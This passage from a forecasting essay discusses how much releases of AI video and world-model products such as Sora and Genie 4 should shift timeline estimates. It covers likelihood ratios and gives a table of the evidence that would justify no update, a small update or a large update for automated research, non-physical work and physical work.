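A share of 5 per cent causes a delay of about 27 days, and a share of 20 per cent about four months. The delay could be smaller if the video product earns money that buys more computers. CivAI's *Sora is helpful for AGI* argues that the app also gave OpenAI likes, views and comments it could use to improve its world simulator. That feedback helps only if the simulator contributes to general intelligence, and OpenAI withdrew the product within seven months.

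Given these objections, a release usually justifies a small update, and only someone who fully expected it should not update at all. For automated AI research, the likelihood ratio of a release like Genie 4 should be very close to 1, because little in it bears on writing code or designing experiments. The ratio should be a little higher for all non-physical work, because better spatial reasoning might help in some occupations. For physical work, a ratio like the 1.2 in the first example is defensible, but a larger one would require results from real robots.

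### Observations that would justify an update

In the table below, a small update means a likelihood ratio between about 1.1 and 1.5, which would raise a 30 per cent estimate to between 32 and 39 per cent. A large update means a ratio of at least 2, which would raise it to at least 46 per cent. If somebody runs one of these tests properly and finds no gain, the timeline estimate should move later.

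| Milestone | No update | Small update | Large update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Longer sessions, sharper pictures or better physics in a generated world | A developer reports that practice in generated worlds made an agent better at long software tasks | Independent evaluators confirm such a gain on new research tasks, and it grows as the developer adds more kinds of world |
| All non-physical work | Higher scores on puzzles that resemble the training puzzles | A general-purpose model solves unfamiliar spatial problems more often with a world model than without one, for the same computing power | The same comparison shows large gains in many occupations, including on tasks where general-purpose models had stopped improving |
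| Physical work too | Selected clips of a simulated robot doing chores | Real robots improve on several tasks after practice in generated worlds, compared with equal practice in ordinary simulators | Robots trained in generated worlds do unfamiliar jobs in unfamiliar buildings, reliably and at a useful speed, and clearly outperform robots trained without them |
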